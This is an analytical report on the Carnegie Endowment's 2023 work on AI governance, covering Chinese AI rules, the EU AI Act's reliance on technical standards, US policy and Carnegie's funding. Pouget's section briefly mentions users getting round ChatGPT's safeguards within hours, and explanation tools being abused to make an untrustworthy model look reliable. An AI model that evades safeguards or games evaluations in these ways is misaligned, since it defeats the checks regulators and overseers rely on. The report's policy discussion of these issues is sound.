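# The Carnegie Endowment's work on artificial intelligence in 2023

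## The Carnegie Endowment and its AI scholars when ChatGPT arrived

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace is a foreign-policy think tank based in Washington. The industrialist Andrew Carnegie founded it in 1910 to help the world avoid war. It had more than 150 scholars in twenty countries, according to its *2022 Annual Report* (2022), and most worked on regions, wars, nuclear weapons or democracy. In 2023, the year after the American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, a handful of them wrote about how governments make rules for artificial intelligence. They explained how China and the European Union draft such rules and proposed a confidential government register of the largest AI models. They argued over whether superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that surpasses people in virtually all domains, should shape policy. Some also took part in the British government's summit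 on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November.

AI was still a side subject at Carnegie. In December 2023, the head of each program picked the year's best piece for *Carnegie’s Must-Read Pieces From 2023* (2023), and two of the thirteen picks were about AI. The Asia Program chose Matt Sheehan's study of how China makes its AI regulations, and the Technology and International Affairs Program chose a proposal for an international scientific panel on AI safety. These choices roughly match how the programs divided the work on AI. The Asia Program covered China, while the Technology Program covered Europe, the United States and international institutions. The division wasn't strict, and Sheehan also wrote for the Technology Program.

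Carnegie's centres abroad added less that year. Raluca Csernatoni of Carnegie Europe published a commentary in October, but her long paper, *Charting the Geopolitics and European Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), came out only the following March. The Carnegie Endowment's *2024 Annual Report* (2024) lists Carnegie India's research on models for national AI regulation among the institution's achievements and describes AI as a major priority that emerged in 2024. The 2023 papers were therefore mostly the work of a few people in Washington, before AI became a major priority for the institution.

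### Authors, independence and money

Sheehan specialises in China's AI industry and technology policy, and had earlier written a book on how China and California collaborate and compete. Hadrien Pouget did technical research on checking that AI systems behave as intended before moving to European product standards. In December 2022 he wrote an explainer, *Institutional Context*, for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies. Pouget (2022) argued that the EU's proposed AI Act borrows so much from common EU frameworks that nobody can properly understand it without them. Matt O'Shaughnessy, a visiting fellow, had a background in machine learning.

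Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Carnegie's president from 2021 to 2026, was the lawyer of the four. He had sat on the Supreme Court of California, taught at Stanford and served under three US presidents. In *A Generative Moment* (2023), a general essay on AI for Microsoft Unlocked, he expected the technology's spread to bring "soul-searching about our lives and institutions", along with distress and conflict.

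Carnegie takes no institutional positions on public policy, and a notice under each publication assigns the views to its authors. The registry of large AI models that Cuéllar, Carnegie's president, proposed with two co-authors in July 2023 was therefore not Carnegie policy, and a visiting fellow remained free to publish a paper that argued the other way. Carnegie staff did not always keep to the rule. Arthur Nelson, the Technology Program's deputy director, attributed the AI safety panel in the December list to Carnegie rather than to the proposal's authors, describing it as "the very institution that Carnegie calls for".

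Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with a program on risks from advanced AI, recommended $597,717 over two years for a project on international AI governance under Sheehan. A later grant record, Good Ventures' *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace — AI Governance Research (2025)* (2025), dates that support to March 2022 and lists another $443,732 for him in April 2025. Carnegie's 2022 report mentions "a large grant from a major U.S. foundation" for work on Chinese AI without naming the foundation. This is almost certainly the same money, since its donor list puts Open Philanthropy in the $550,000 to $999,999 band for the Asia Program.

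The Technology Program's funding is harder to connect to particular papers because Carnegie publishes gifts by program and size, so an outsider cannot tell whether any of the money supported a given paper. Carnegie's undated donor list, *Technology and International Affairs Program*, includes Microsoft, Facebook, Amazon Web Services, several foreign ministries, Open Philanthropy and the Hewlett Foundation. Between July 2023 and June 2024, according to the 2024 report, the McGovern and Tides foundations each gave the program between $1 million and $2 million. Google gave $550,000 to $999,999, shared between the program and Carnegie's circle of corporate supporters, and OpenAI gave $100,000 to $249,999. Both companies build the kind of model that the proposed registry would have covered.

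The funding policy on the Carnegie Endowment's *Support Carnegie* page bars donors from approving drafts, choosing participants or influencing findings. If Carnegie follows it, the policy protects a paper's conclusions. It does less to protect the choice of subjects, since a donor can still pay for a project it wants, as Open Philanthropy did with Sheehan's.

### The year's publications and events

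- January: Pouget warns that the EU's AI Act will depend on technical standards that do not yet exist.
- 14 February: O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan (2023), in *Lessons From the World’s Two Experiments in AI Governance*, compare the European and Chinese approaches.
- 3 May: Pouget and O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *Reconciling the U.S. Approach to AI*, describe how American AI policy works without a central law.
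- 14 June: Microsoft Unlocked publishes Cuéllar's essay.
- July: Sheehan publishes his study of Chinese rule-making. Cuéllar and his co-authors propose the model registry.
- September: O'Shaughnessy argues that hype about superintelligence could lead policy astray.
- 19 October: Csernatoni (2023), in *Generative AI Poses Challenges for Europe*, urges Brussels to work with partners on norms for trustworthy AI.
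- Late October: Cuéllar and others propose the International Panel on AI Safety, on the model of the UN's climate panel.
- 1–2 November: Governments, companies and researchers meet at Bletchley Park.
- 14 November: Cuéllar hosts Arati Prabhakar, the White House science director, two weeks after President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI.

### Horizontal and vertical regulation

Much of the work that followed used terms from the February article. O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan wrote that a government that wants to regulate AI first has to choose between two approaches. A horizontal approach uses one comprehensive law to cover the many effects AI can have, while a vertical approach uses separate rules for different applications or types of AI. The EU leaned towards the horizontal approach and China towards the vertical one, though neither followed its approach purely.

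The EU's draft AI Act sorted applications by risk, and the tier determined the legal burden:

| Risk tier | Examples in the February 2023 article | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring, certain uses of biometrics | Ban |
| High | Hiring, law enforcement | Requirements before and after a product reaches the market |
| Limited | Chatbots, emotion detection | Transparency duties only |
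| Minimal | Most uses of AI | Voluntary measures |

This scheme is attractive because regulators can place a new use in an existing tier without inventing new instruments for it. But it is imprecise, because one law cannot specify in detail what a safe hiring tool and a safe medical device each require. The draft therefore set broad duties, which EU lawyers call essential requirements, and left European standards bodies to supply the technical detail. Courts and national regulators would settle the rest over several years. O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan saw two dangers in this delegation. National regulators might interpret the same duty differently, which would undo the main benefit of having one law. Industry has also historically driven the standards process, so weak standards could undermine a strong statute.

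ChatGPT also exposed a gap in the tiers, which classify AI by use. A foundation model (a large general-purpose model such as GPT-4) has no single use. The article put chatbots in the limited tier, as the draft did. By the time the EU adopted the Act in 2024, its legislators had added separate obligations for general-purpose models. They had also moved emotion recognition up the scale, banning it in workplaces and schools and classifying most other uses as high-risk.

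China had first regulated recommendation algorithms, the software that selects what users see, and then deep synthesis, its term for content that algorithms generate or alter. Because each regulation was narrow, it could impose specific duties. The first required companies to avoid overly demanding workloads for delivery drivers, and the second required them to obtain consent before manipulating a person's face or voice. Neither duty would make sense in the other regulation or in a general law. Vertical rules usually risk falling behind the technology, but O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan thought China partly avoided this because some of its requirements were so vague that officials could demand almost any change from a company. That flexibility shifts power from companies to the state, and a country with stronger courts might be unable or unwilling to copy it.

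Their main conclusion was that "neither approach can stand fully on its own". A horizontal law needs specialised bodies to make it specific, and vertical rules need shared tools so that each agency doesn't start from nothing and leave companies with a confusing set of requirements. China already had one such tool in its algorithm registry, a government database that both regulations required developers to file with. The right mixture depends on a country's institutions. A horizontal law requires a legislature able to amend it as the technology changes, while vertical rules require agencies that coordinate and have enough money and expertise to deal with the companies they regulate.

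This is persuasive as an argument about design, but there was little evidence of results to support it. The AI Act was still a draft in February 2023, and China's deep synthesis rules had applied for about a month. The article offered lessons from "successes and failures" that had mostly not happened yet. Its conclusion also fits almost any working legal system, since almost all of them combine general statutes with specialised rules. The list of conditions is the useful part, because a government can check in advance whether its legislature and agencies meet them.

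### The American approach

The United States met few of them. O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan described it as having horizontal principles but little binding law to back them, and in May Pouget and O'Shaughnessy examined U.S. policy at length. They wrote that observers looking for an American equivalent of the AI Act tended to conclude that Washington had done nothing, or to mistake one document for the whole strategy. They proposed looking instead at how power is divided. Congress gives agencies their structure, money and legal authority, the White House guides them, and the agencies carry out the policy.

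Congress had spent heavily on AI research but done little to regulate the technology. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 directed billions of dollars to research and ordered the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal measurement agency, to write a framework for managing AI risks. The institute published it in January 2023, stressing that it was voluntary and even encouraging organisations to use only the parts they wanted. Bills to regulate companies' use of AI, such as the Algorithmic Accountability Act, made little progress. Agencies gained expertise but no new powers, so any agency that wanted to police AI had to reinterpret laws it already enforced. Pouget and O'Shaughnessy thought the voluntary framework could still matter, because the institute's 2014 cybersecurity framework was later incorporated into executive orders and legislation, but they thought it far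 from clear that the AI framework would follow the same path.

The White House was freer to take policy positions. Its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, published in October 2022, set out what people should be able to expect from automated systems, including privacy and protection from discrimination. Critics called it toothless, and a disclaimer in the document said that it was not official US policy. Pouget and O'Shaughnessy answered that the White House normally works by steering agencies. It reviews their draft regulations, nominates their heads and can bind them through executive orders. They also found more continuity between presidents than the rhetoric suggested. Donald Trump's first administration had also told agencies to consider civil rights and privacy, while pressing them to prefer nonbinding measures, and Biden had neither enforced nor repealed Trump's AI orders.

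That continuity ended in January 2025, when Trump revoked Biden's main AI order on the first day of his second term. Pouget and O'Shaughnessy came closer to anticipating this in another passage of the May paper, where they warned that new administrations can change how agencies interpret the law. Their example was the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, where Trump's staff had taken a hands-off approach to lenders' algorithms and Biden's appointees then tightened the rules.

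The agencies' record was uneven. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission was working out how anti-discrimination law applies to hiring software, and the Federal Trade Commission had warned companies against exaggerating what their AI could do. But the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees the agencies for the president, was more than a year late with guidance on government AI that Congress had ordered in 2020. Police and national security agencies mostly set their own procedures.

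The late guidance is a good test of the three-part account. Prabhakar told her Carnegie audience in *The Future of AI Governance* (Cuéllar and Prabhakar, 2023) that the budget office issued a draft in November 2023, right after Biden's executive order. Congress had called for the guidance years earlier, but the office acted only after the president pushed. The order also went further than the steering that Pouget and O'Shaughnessy had described as typical, because it set up monitoring of extremely large computing runs so that the government would know when someone was training a new frontier model, meaning one at least as capable as the best of its time.

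They wrote that comprehensive AI legislation did not "currently appear likely" in Congress, because control of the two chambers was divided and neither party had much interest in a major law covering AI across sectors. They thought narrower bills on privacy, platform transparency or children's safety online might pass. The main forecast has held, even though divided control ended when Republicans took both chambers in January 2025. Members of Congress have introduced bills to regulate frontier AI, but none had become law by late 2026.

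## How China makes AI rules: Matt Sheehan's study

China moved earlier than the United States and began issuing binding national rules on algorithms in 2021, but few people abroad read them closely. Some commentators dismissed them because the Communist Party can disregard its own rules. Others, including Chuck Schumer, then US Senate majority leader, cited them as a warning that a rival might write the world's rules. In *China’s AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Sheehan (2023) objected that neither group had examined the regulations themselves. The paper was published on 10 July as the first in a planned series of three.

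Sheehan called his method reverse engineering. He started with a finished regulation and split it into its terms, concepts and specific requirements. He then followed each component back through state media, academic work and conversations with Chinese policy advisers to find who had introduced it and why. For example, he traced the phrase "algorithmic recommendation" to a 2017 campaign in the party press against the news apps of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok.

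Sheehan studied only national documents that explicitly and primarily target AI or algorithms, so he left out the 2021 privacy law, local rules on self-driving cars and the policies that subsidise the industry. The study therefore explains more about how one regulator and its advisers write rules than about how China governs AI as a whole.

### The three regulations

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), a regulator whose main job is to control online content, led the drafting of the three regulations that Sheehan thought most important.

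| Regulation | Dates | Original worry | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | Final text December 2021, in force March 2022 | Software choosing which news people see | Promote approved content; let users switch recommendations off; avoid unreasonable price discrimination; protect the pay and rest of workers whose schedules an algorithm sets |
| Deep synthesis | Final text November 2022, in force January 2023 | Deepfakes, meaning realistic fabricated images or sound | Label generated content; register users under their real names; remind them to get consent before editing someone's face or voice; block fake news |
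| Generative AI | Draft April 2023 | Chatbots such as ChatGPT | Use training data that is true, accurate, objective and diverse; produce "true and accurate" output; avoid discrimination; respect intellectual property |

Some of these duties reflect concerns other than censorship. Sheehan put information control first among Beijing's goals, but he also believed that the people who shape the rules sincerely cared about how AI affects ordinary Chinese people, a concern foreign readers tend to overlook. A third goal was to make China the world leader in AI by 2030. These goals conflict, most obviously in the generative AI draft, where strict control of output threatened the industry Beijing wanted to lead the world.

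The CAC also issues a new regulation when an existing one has gaps. The deep synthesis rules already covered generated text, yet officials started on a new regulation within months, because labeling that text does little about a chatbot's false statements and because the old rules applied only to services provided over the internet. Companies must then comply with overlapping regulations. Chinese regulators accept the resulting confusion as a consequence of keeping up with the technology.

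### What developers file in the algorithm registry

The 2021 regulation created the algorithm registry, and the two later texts reused it. A Chinese provider has to file with the registry within ten working days of launching an algorithm that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The registry is unrelated to the model registry that Cuéllar and his co-authors proposed.

The regulation requires little more than the algorithm's name, type and use, plus a security self-assessment. In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, the second paper of the series, Sheehan (2024) found the other requirements in a user manual that the CAC posted for companies. Screenshots in the manual show that providers must list every open-source and self-built dataset they trained on and declare whether the input data contains biometric or identity information. The CAC publishes only a short, nontechnical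 part of each filing and withholds the rest as trade secrets.

Companies must disclose each algorithm separately, rather than filing once per company or product. Some have had to make more than five filings for a single app, with separate entries for personalised recommendations, content filtering and so on. This requirement reflects a belief that regulators must understand individual algorithms and perhaps intervene in them. At an early meeting with ByteDance about its filings, CAC officials reportedly "displayed little understanding of the technical details", and the company's staff had to explain their systems in metaphors.

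Sheehan nevertheless thought that foreign governments could learn from the registry's design, whatever their view of Chinese censorship. He compared the registry to scaffolding. Once it exists, the drafters of a new regulation can order another group of developers to file, and the CAC can change the form as it learns what information it needs. He admitted that the information collected so far might prove useless.

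The same flexibility let the CAC turn a reporting duty into something close to a licence. From 2023 it accepted generative AI filings only once it was satisfied that a model was safe enough, although the regulation had not explicitly changed the process. That October, a Chinese standards body proposed numerical tests for models to pass before registration. Objectionable material would have to make up less than 4 percent of each training dataset, and more than 90 percent of a model's answers to sensitive prompts would have to be acceptable. The draft also covered how often a model could refuse to answer.

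The system has still grown quickly. In a paper on Chinese AI policy (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Sheehan and fellow Carnegie scholar Scott Singer counted 238 generative AI services filed with the CAC in 2024, up from 64 in 2023. China had approved thousands of algorithm filings of all types by October 2025, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

### The policy funnel

To explain where such rules come from, Sheehan proposed a model with four layers, which he called a policy funnel:

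- **Real-world roots.** A new technology, business model or scandal creates a problem. Economic and political conditions limit the possible responses.
- **Xi Jinping and party ideology.** The leader's worldview and party doctrine determine what counts as a problem and exclude some solutions.
- **The world of ideas.** Scholars, think tanks, journalists, engineers and corporate lobbyists argue about remedies.
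- **The party and state bureaucracies.** Ministries and party bodies compete to turn proposals into binding text.

Sheehan found no sign that Xi had intervened personally in AI regulation, though outsiders often assume that he decides everything of importance. Xi had intervened in other matters, such as the crackdown on private tutoring and the cancelled share offering of the payments company Ant Group. State media had not described him as directing the AI regulations, and the regulations lacked the uncompromising approach to trade-offs that usually marks his involvement. Xi said in 2018 that AI must be safe, reliable and controllable, and left others to work out what that meant. This argument relies on an absence of evidence about a secretive system, so it needs support from cases in which someone can trace a clause to its origin.

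According to Sheehan, proposals "pinball" between the layers, and both the order and the weight of the layers change with the issue. Most of the activity on AI had taken place in the world of ideas and the bureaucracies. Because the four layers can come in any order, nearly any history of a regulation would fit the model, which makes it almost impossible to refute. The funnel is more useful for showing where to look for early signs of a rule than for predicting what the rule will contain.

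### The generative AI rules, from ChatGPT to the final text

OpenAI released ChatGPT five days after Chinese regulators finalised the deep synthesis regulation. The release prompted a regulatory response, but conditions in China limited how far it could go. Singer and Sheehan point out that growth had fallen to 3.1 percent in 2022 and that youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent the following June. At the time, American export controls on advanced chips also looked like a possible threat to the survival of Chinese AI.

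Ideology determined how officials understood the problem. The party expects to control what people read, but a chatbot composes a new answer for every user. The CAC's April 2023 draft would therefore have required providers to "embody Core Socialist Values" and held them responsible for the truth of both their training data and their output. No company could have promised to comply, because developers train language models on text from millions of websites, much of it wrong, and the models sometimes invent facts.

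The world of ideas then became unusually active, as Chinese scholars held roundtables and published proposals to soften particular provisions. Baidu, which had released an invitation-only version of its chatbot Ernie Bot a month before the draft, quietly lobbied for similar changes. Zhang Linghan, a leading scholar of AI law, titled an analysis "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security", a phrase common in party circles.

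The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, signed the final measures directly after the CAC and ahead of five other bodies. The order of signatures matters in China because it indicates influence, which affects budgets and careers. In this case, the CAC wrote its text first, and much of the argument that led to changes came afterwards.

The final measures appeared within days of Sheehan's paper, which now carries a note calling them "significantly less restrictive". Providers no longer have to guarantee that their training data is true and accurate, but must take effective steps to improve its quality and to make the output more accurate and reliable, which a company can do. The measures also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. They keep the political content rules and the duty to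 file.

The CAC was tightening the registry while the wording of the rules softened, so comparing only the two legal texts would exaggerate how much Beijing had relaxed its supervision. Singer and Sheehan describe the technical standards that followed as still highly burdensome, though clearer about what a developer must do.

### What the 2024 sequel added

The first paper mostly asserted that outsiders had shaped the rules. The sequel, published in February 2024, supplied evidence from the two earlier regulations.

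The story begins with Toutiao, ByteDance's news app. In December 2016 the company's founder, Zhang Yiming, told a business magazine that his app did not need an editor-in-chief and would not push values on its users. The *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, published a rebuttal that month. In September 2017 its website published attacks on recommendation algorithms on three consecutive days, and in April 2018 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) made app stores block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks. Since 1949 the party had been able to hold a person responsible for featuring a story, but Toutiao let software decide which stories to feature.

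The protections for delivery workers had a different origin. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* described how the algorithms of two delivery companies, Meituan and Ele.me, set delivery times so short that riders ran red lights and some died. The article drew on years of fieldwork by Chinese sociologists and caused a public outcry. Advisers who had worked on the regulation told Sheehan that the article and the outcry had led to the clauses on workers. This is the best evidence in either paper that a rule can start outside the state.

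Sheehan could not establish how the term "deep synthesis" got into the regulation. In May 2020 the research institute of Tencent, the owner of WeChat, published a report recommending it as a more neutral term than "deepfakes". It had never appeared in Chinese state media before. The party's Central Committee still wrote of deepfakes when it called for rules on them that December, but in January 2022 the CAC used "deep synthesis" in the title of its draft. Sheehan suspected that Tencent's success had partly backfired, because its report applied the term to many harmless kinds of generated content and the regulation then covered them too.

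The sequel also describes the drafting procedure. A bureau within the CAC writes a text, sometimes with help from outside experts, who may number more than a hundred for a single regulation. The text goes to the CAC's other bureaus and then to other ministries. The CAC then publishes it for comment, revises it and sends it to the ministries again. Agencies that sign the final version can add provisions that reflect their own concerns. For instance, the recommendation rules gained a ban on using algorithms for monopolistic practices when the antitrust authority became a signatory.

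During the consultations, one expert mentioned New York City's directory of the algorithms its agencies use, which lets citizens inspect their government. The directory may have helped inspire China's registry, although the registry mainly lets the government inspect companies.

Sheehan promised a third paper on the generative AI debates. His 2025 paper with Singer covers that subject, but as one episode in a longer history, and it is not presented as the end of the series. He has not reconstructed the generative AI regulation, the most important one, in the detail he gave the first two.

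### If the party can ignore its own rules

Sheehan argued that the regulations change what Chinese companies build, and that the results spread abroad through exported products and research into ways of complying. He accepted that Xi and the party can disregard the regulations, which was why sceptics called them meaningless.

Some evidence supports this. In July 2022 an engineering manager at one of the delivery platforms told Sheehan that changing the delivery algorithm had become a top priority. Meituan stated in its registry filing that its system calculates four delivery times and uses the longest. Other platforms added switches for turning recommendations off. But many provisions were too vague to enforce, including an order to "actively transmit positive energy". Sheehan had only anecdotes about whether riders were better off, and these suggested that their work was still gruelling.

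He also conceded that the rules protect Chinese citizens from companies but not from the party-state. While ministries wrote protections for delivery workers, police were detaining the leaders of their strikes. His reply is therefore good enough for understanding how Chinese AI products will behave, but it gives no reason to hope that the regulations will restrain censorship or surveillance, and Sheehan never claimed that it did.

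### His forecasts against events up to late 2026

Sheehan expected the separate regulations to culminate in a comprehensive national AI law. The State Council, roughly China's cabinet, had announced in June 2023 that it would start preparing one. He wrote that a draft could appear in late 2023 or 2024, followed by six to eighteen months of revision. On that timetable, revision would have ended by mid-2026 at the latest. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported in November that China still had no dedicated national law on AI.

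In 2024, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published a translation titled *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China*. The text looks like a bill, but Chinese scholars wrote it as a proposal. According to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*, the legislature included AI legislation in its plans for 2025 and 2026, but there was no official draft.

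The forecast relied on an analogy with the internet, which ministries had regulated piecemeal for years before the legislature combined their rules in the Cybersecurity Law of 2017. Sheehan expected AI regulation to follow the same course, but faster. He underestimated how much a weak economy would change the government's priorities. Singer and Sheehan later explained that Beijing had delayed the AI law during its push for growth and had adjusted existing rules instead. In 2025 the legislature added a general article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. It requires the state to support AI while strengthening ethics and safety supervision, but sets no detailed duties for companies.

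The forecast of the larger law's timing was wrong, though officials keep promising the law and it may still come. In May 2025, Trivium China's *Still no timeline for an AI Law* (2025) noted that the law had not moved up the State Council's list of priorities. In March 2026 the head of the legislature's standing committee offered more research on the subject, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions* (2026). In the preface to its plan for that year, translated in China IP Law Update's *China State Council’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan*, the State Council promises to accelerate comprehensive AI legislation. But the plan includes no AI law among the fourteen bills scheduled for submission or the many others in preparation. An NDRC official repeated the promise on 3 November 2026.

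Sheehan was more accurate about the CAC, whose lead he expected to weaken as regulation moved beyond online content. The NDRC's involvement in the 2023 measures was an early sign of this, and by 2026 its officials were the ones announcing progress on the national law. On 26 November 2026 the National Data Administration, which did not exist when Sheehan wrote, published draft rules on the use of data to train and run AI models. Legal Daily's *国家数据局拟进一步完善数据规则赋能人工智能创新发展* (2026) reported that the twelve measures would apply property rights in data to AI and encourage companies to pay for data.

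The CAC still handles the subjects closest to its original job. In December 2025, according to the legal directory Chambers, it issued draft rules for AI services that imitate a human personality and form emotional bonds with users. Sheehan had predicted this division by subject, but he was less accurate about which agencies would gain from it. He singled out the science and industry ministries and did not include the NDRC among the agencies to watch.

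Sheehan's claim about global leadership is harder to test because it concerns motives. He called global leadership a "nice-to-have" for Beijing, not a significant reason for the regulations. He argued that a government that wanted to lead the world's debate on AI would hardly have started with recommendation algorithms, in a regulation that never mentions artificial intelligence. Chinese advisers had even found it a burden to go first, because they had hoped to learn from the EU's AI Act. His explanation still holds for the rules of 2021 and 2022.

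It is a poor guide to what Beijing did next. In October 2023, a few weeks before attending the Bletchley Park summit, China issued a Global AI Governance Initiative. On 6 November 2026, its legislature ratified an agreement to establish a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). China had also led work on 78 international AI standards, according to its market regulator's count, reported in People's Daily Online's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). These efforts suggest that Beijing sees international influence as more than a small bonus, though they do not prove that it writes its domestic rules for a foreign audience. Its domestic and international aims may be merging. In Now Finance's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*, an NDRC spokesman promises to speed up the AI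 law and to offer a plan for AI governance with Chinese characteristics, but does not specify to whom.

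## How the EU turns its AI Act into technical standards: Hadrien Pouget's analysis

Unlike China's narrow regulations, the EU's AI Act leaves most of its technical detail to private standards bodies. In *The EU’s AI Act Is Barreling Toward AI Standards*, which the website Lawfare published on 12 January 2023, Pouget (2023) argued that writing technical standards for AI "may well be an impossibility".

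### How a vague duty becomes a test

The EU has divided product law between legislators and standards bodies since 1985, as the European Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman. Standards that support a law in this way are called harmonised standards. Earlier EU digital laws, such as the General Data Protection Regulation, did not use this approach, according to *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*. The draft AI Act followed the product-safety model. It required "suitable risk management measures" and tests against "appropriate" metrics, but did not define "suitable" or "appropriate".

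The route from such a phrase to a product on sale has seven steps:

1. The Commission, the EU's executive, sends a formal request to European standards bodies. For AI it chose CEN and CENELEC, which bring together the national standards bodies. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* dates the request to 22 May 2023, four months after Pouget's article.
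2. The national bodies nominate experts, who draft the standards in a technical committee.
3. The committee consults industry and civil society, and the national bodies vote.
4. Reviewers check that the requirements are "objectively verifiable". Their checklist asks for reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices.
5. The Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Only then does the standard carry a presumption of conformity.
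6. The company assesses its own product or, where the law requires it, hires an outside assessor known as a notified body.
7. National market surveillance authorities have the last word and can keep a product off the market.

The presumption of conformity gives a voluntary standard much of the force of law. A company that follows the standard counts as meeting the matching requirements of the Act, and the burden of proof shifts to the authorities, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. A company that uses its own method must typically prove that the method protects consumers at least as well. So if the experts choose a poor test in the second step, a bad system can pass, and a regulator must then prove that it is unlawful.

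### Why Pouget thought neural networks would defeat the standards

Most of the recent progress in AI comes from neural networks, programs that learn patterns from data instead of following hand-written rules. Pouget argued that nobody knew how to make them reliable, or even how to test whether they were. An image model can learn to recognise the background of a picture instead of the object in it. Other models rely on patterns in the pixels that people cannot see, and researchers discovered this only when they thought to test for it.

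A standard has to specify its tests in advance, but neural networks tend to fail in ways nobody anticipated. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to refuse dangerous requests and tested whether it did, but users got around its safeguards within hours. Pouget therefore thought any set of tests for "robustness" or "accuracy" would probably have large gaps.

Regulators often respond to this problem by requiring transparency and human oversight, so that a person can catch what the tests missed. Pouget called such measures wishful thinking for the moment. He gave the example of LIME and SHAP, two well-known tools for explaining a model's individual decisions. A 2020 study had shown that people could abuse them to make an untrustworthy model look reliable. A company could therefore give a misleading explanation and still satisfy a rule that requires one.

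He added that the failures already in the news, such as a Tesla on autopilot missing a stop sign, happened because no adequate precaution existed, and he saw little hope that standards writers would find one where the leading engineers had failed. This is a good argument against expecting a standard to guarantee safety, but a weaker one against a standard that only reduces risk, which is all that many safety rules achieve.

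Pouget conceded that for narrow, low-risk applications, imperfect tools and standards written for the particular use could be enough. Requirements to monitor systems and keep records would also help expose bad systems. But the Act's standards were mainly for high-risk uses, where he feared that paperwork would create false confidence.

His later work suggests that a product's narrow purpose matters more than its low risk. In *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (2024), Pouget and Ranj Zuhdi, a consultant on medical software, pointed out that many AI-based medical devices had already received the EU's conformity mark without any standard for AI in them. They counted 240 marked devices between 2015 and March 2020, more than half of them for radiology. Regulators could judge most of these products because each did one task and had been trained on a well-defined, closed dataset.

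### Weak standards, unfinished standards or a very high bar

Pouget saw three possible outcomes. In one, CEN and CENELEC could produce weak standards by adopting existing tests, some of which developers can game. Dangerous systems would then reach the market with legal approval. He thought this might be the most likely result if the EU left everything to the standards bodies, where industry has a large influence. Human rights organisations were already nervous about the arrangement because the standards bodies know far more about physical safety than about equality or justice.

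The standards could instead be unhelpful or unfinished. Most published AI standards avoided technical detail. Under the US standards institute's risk framework, for example, organisations should plan and document their responses to serious risks, but the framework does not define an adequate response. A European standard that vague should fail the check for verifiability. If reviewers kept rejecting drafts, the Commission could write its own technical rules, called common specifications. If it did not, or if the Act took effect before the standards were ready, assessors and market authorities would have to judge each product separately. Pouget expected this to be slow and expensive, with inconsistent rulings.

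The last possibility was to accept that complex systems might be unable to meet the essential requirements. Standards would be so strict that they could exclude neural networks from many uses, and developers would have to show that their system was an exception. Pouget defended this option, arguing that if a system cannot meet minimum expectations, its makers should change it rather than the EU lowering those expectations. But he acknowledged that the EU was under pressure not to fall behind the United States and China, which made this the hardest option to carry out.

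### The dispute over foundation models

By autumn 2023, the separate requirements for foundation models, which the EU had added to the draft after ChatGPT's release, were among the last obstacles to a deal. Some member states hoped that Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany would build powerful models, and they worried that strict rules would hold these startups back. They saw calls for tougher requirements as an attempt by the leading American companies to shut out competitors, and they doubted that the US government would ever restrict its own industry.

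President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October. Two days later, Pouget (2023) argued in *Biden’s AI Order Is Much-Needed Assurance for the EU* that the order could ease these concerns. The voluntary commitments Washington had earlier secured from AI companies were "cold comfort to Europeans", but the order moved towards enforceable requirements, including a duty to report on the most advanced models. He also thought the EU could borrow the order's definitions and leave details to delegated acts, which let the Commission fill in or adjust a law later.

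Pouget's reassurance had little visible effect on France, Germany and Italy, the governments that most needed it. Less than three weeks after his commentary, they jointly proposed codes of conduct for foundation models instead of binding rules.

The December 2023 deal nevertheless kept two levels of binding rules. Every provider of a general-purpose model, the Act's term for a foundation model, must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on its model and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against attack. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Biden's order set the same kind of threshold ten times higher. The Commission can revise the EU figure by delegated act, which is close to what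 Pouget had recommended.

Pouget was therefore more accurate about the order's usefulness as a reference than about its power to reassure. Time pressure probably did more than the order to produce a deal. He had mentioned that without an agreement by the end of the year, the European Parliament elections could delay the Act until late 2024. The American partnership did not last, since Trump revoked the order seven months before the EU's rules on general-purpose models began to apply.

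### What the 2024 article with Ranj Zuhdi added

The 2023 article had explained why AI standards would be hard to write. Pouget and Zuhdi described more precisely what was missing by comparing AI standards with standards that work in older industries.

A maker of medical devices assesses risk by rating the severity and likelihood of each possible harm and combining the two ratings in a grid. The maker then uses a policy on acceptable risk to decide which combinations it can tolerate. The AI Act requires the same exercise for fundamental rights, but nobody has agreed how severe a breach of privacy is, or how much discrimination is acceptable in return for a useful product. The EU's charter contains fifty such rights, and courts normally weigh them. Experts at CEN and CENELEC were reluctant to set thresholds because they felt they lacked both the expertise and the authority.

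Pouget and Zuhdi wanted the Commission to fill this gap. It could decide, for instance, that a consistent 20 percent difference between a job-evaluation system's scores for different protected groups requires further investigation. For a system that controls access to medical care, the limit might be much lower. The proposal partly addresses the 2023 worry about industry-led bodies by moving decisions about rights to a public institution, but it doesn't settle what the limits should be.

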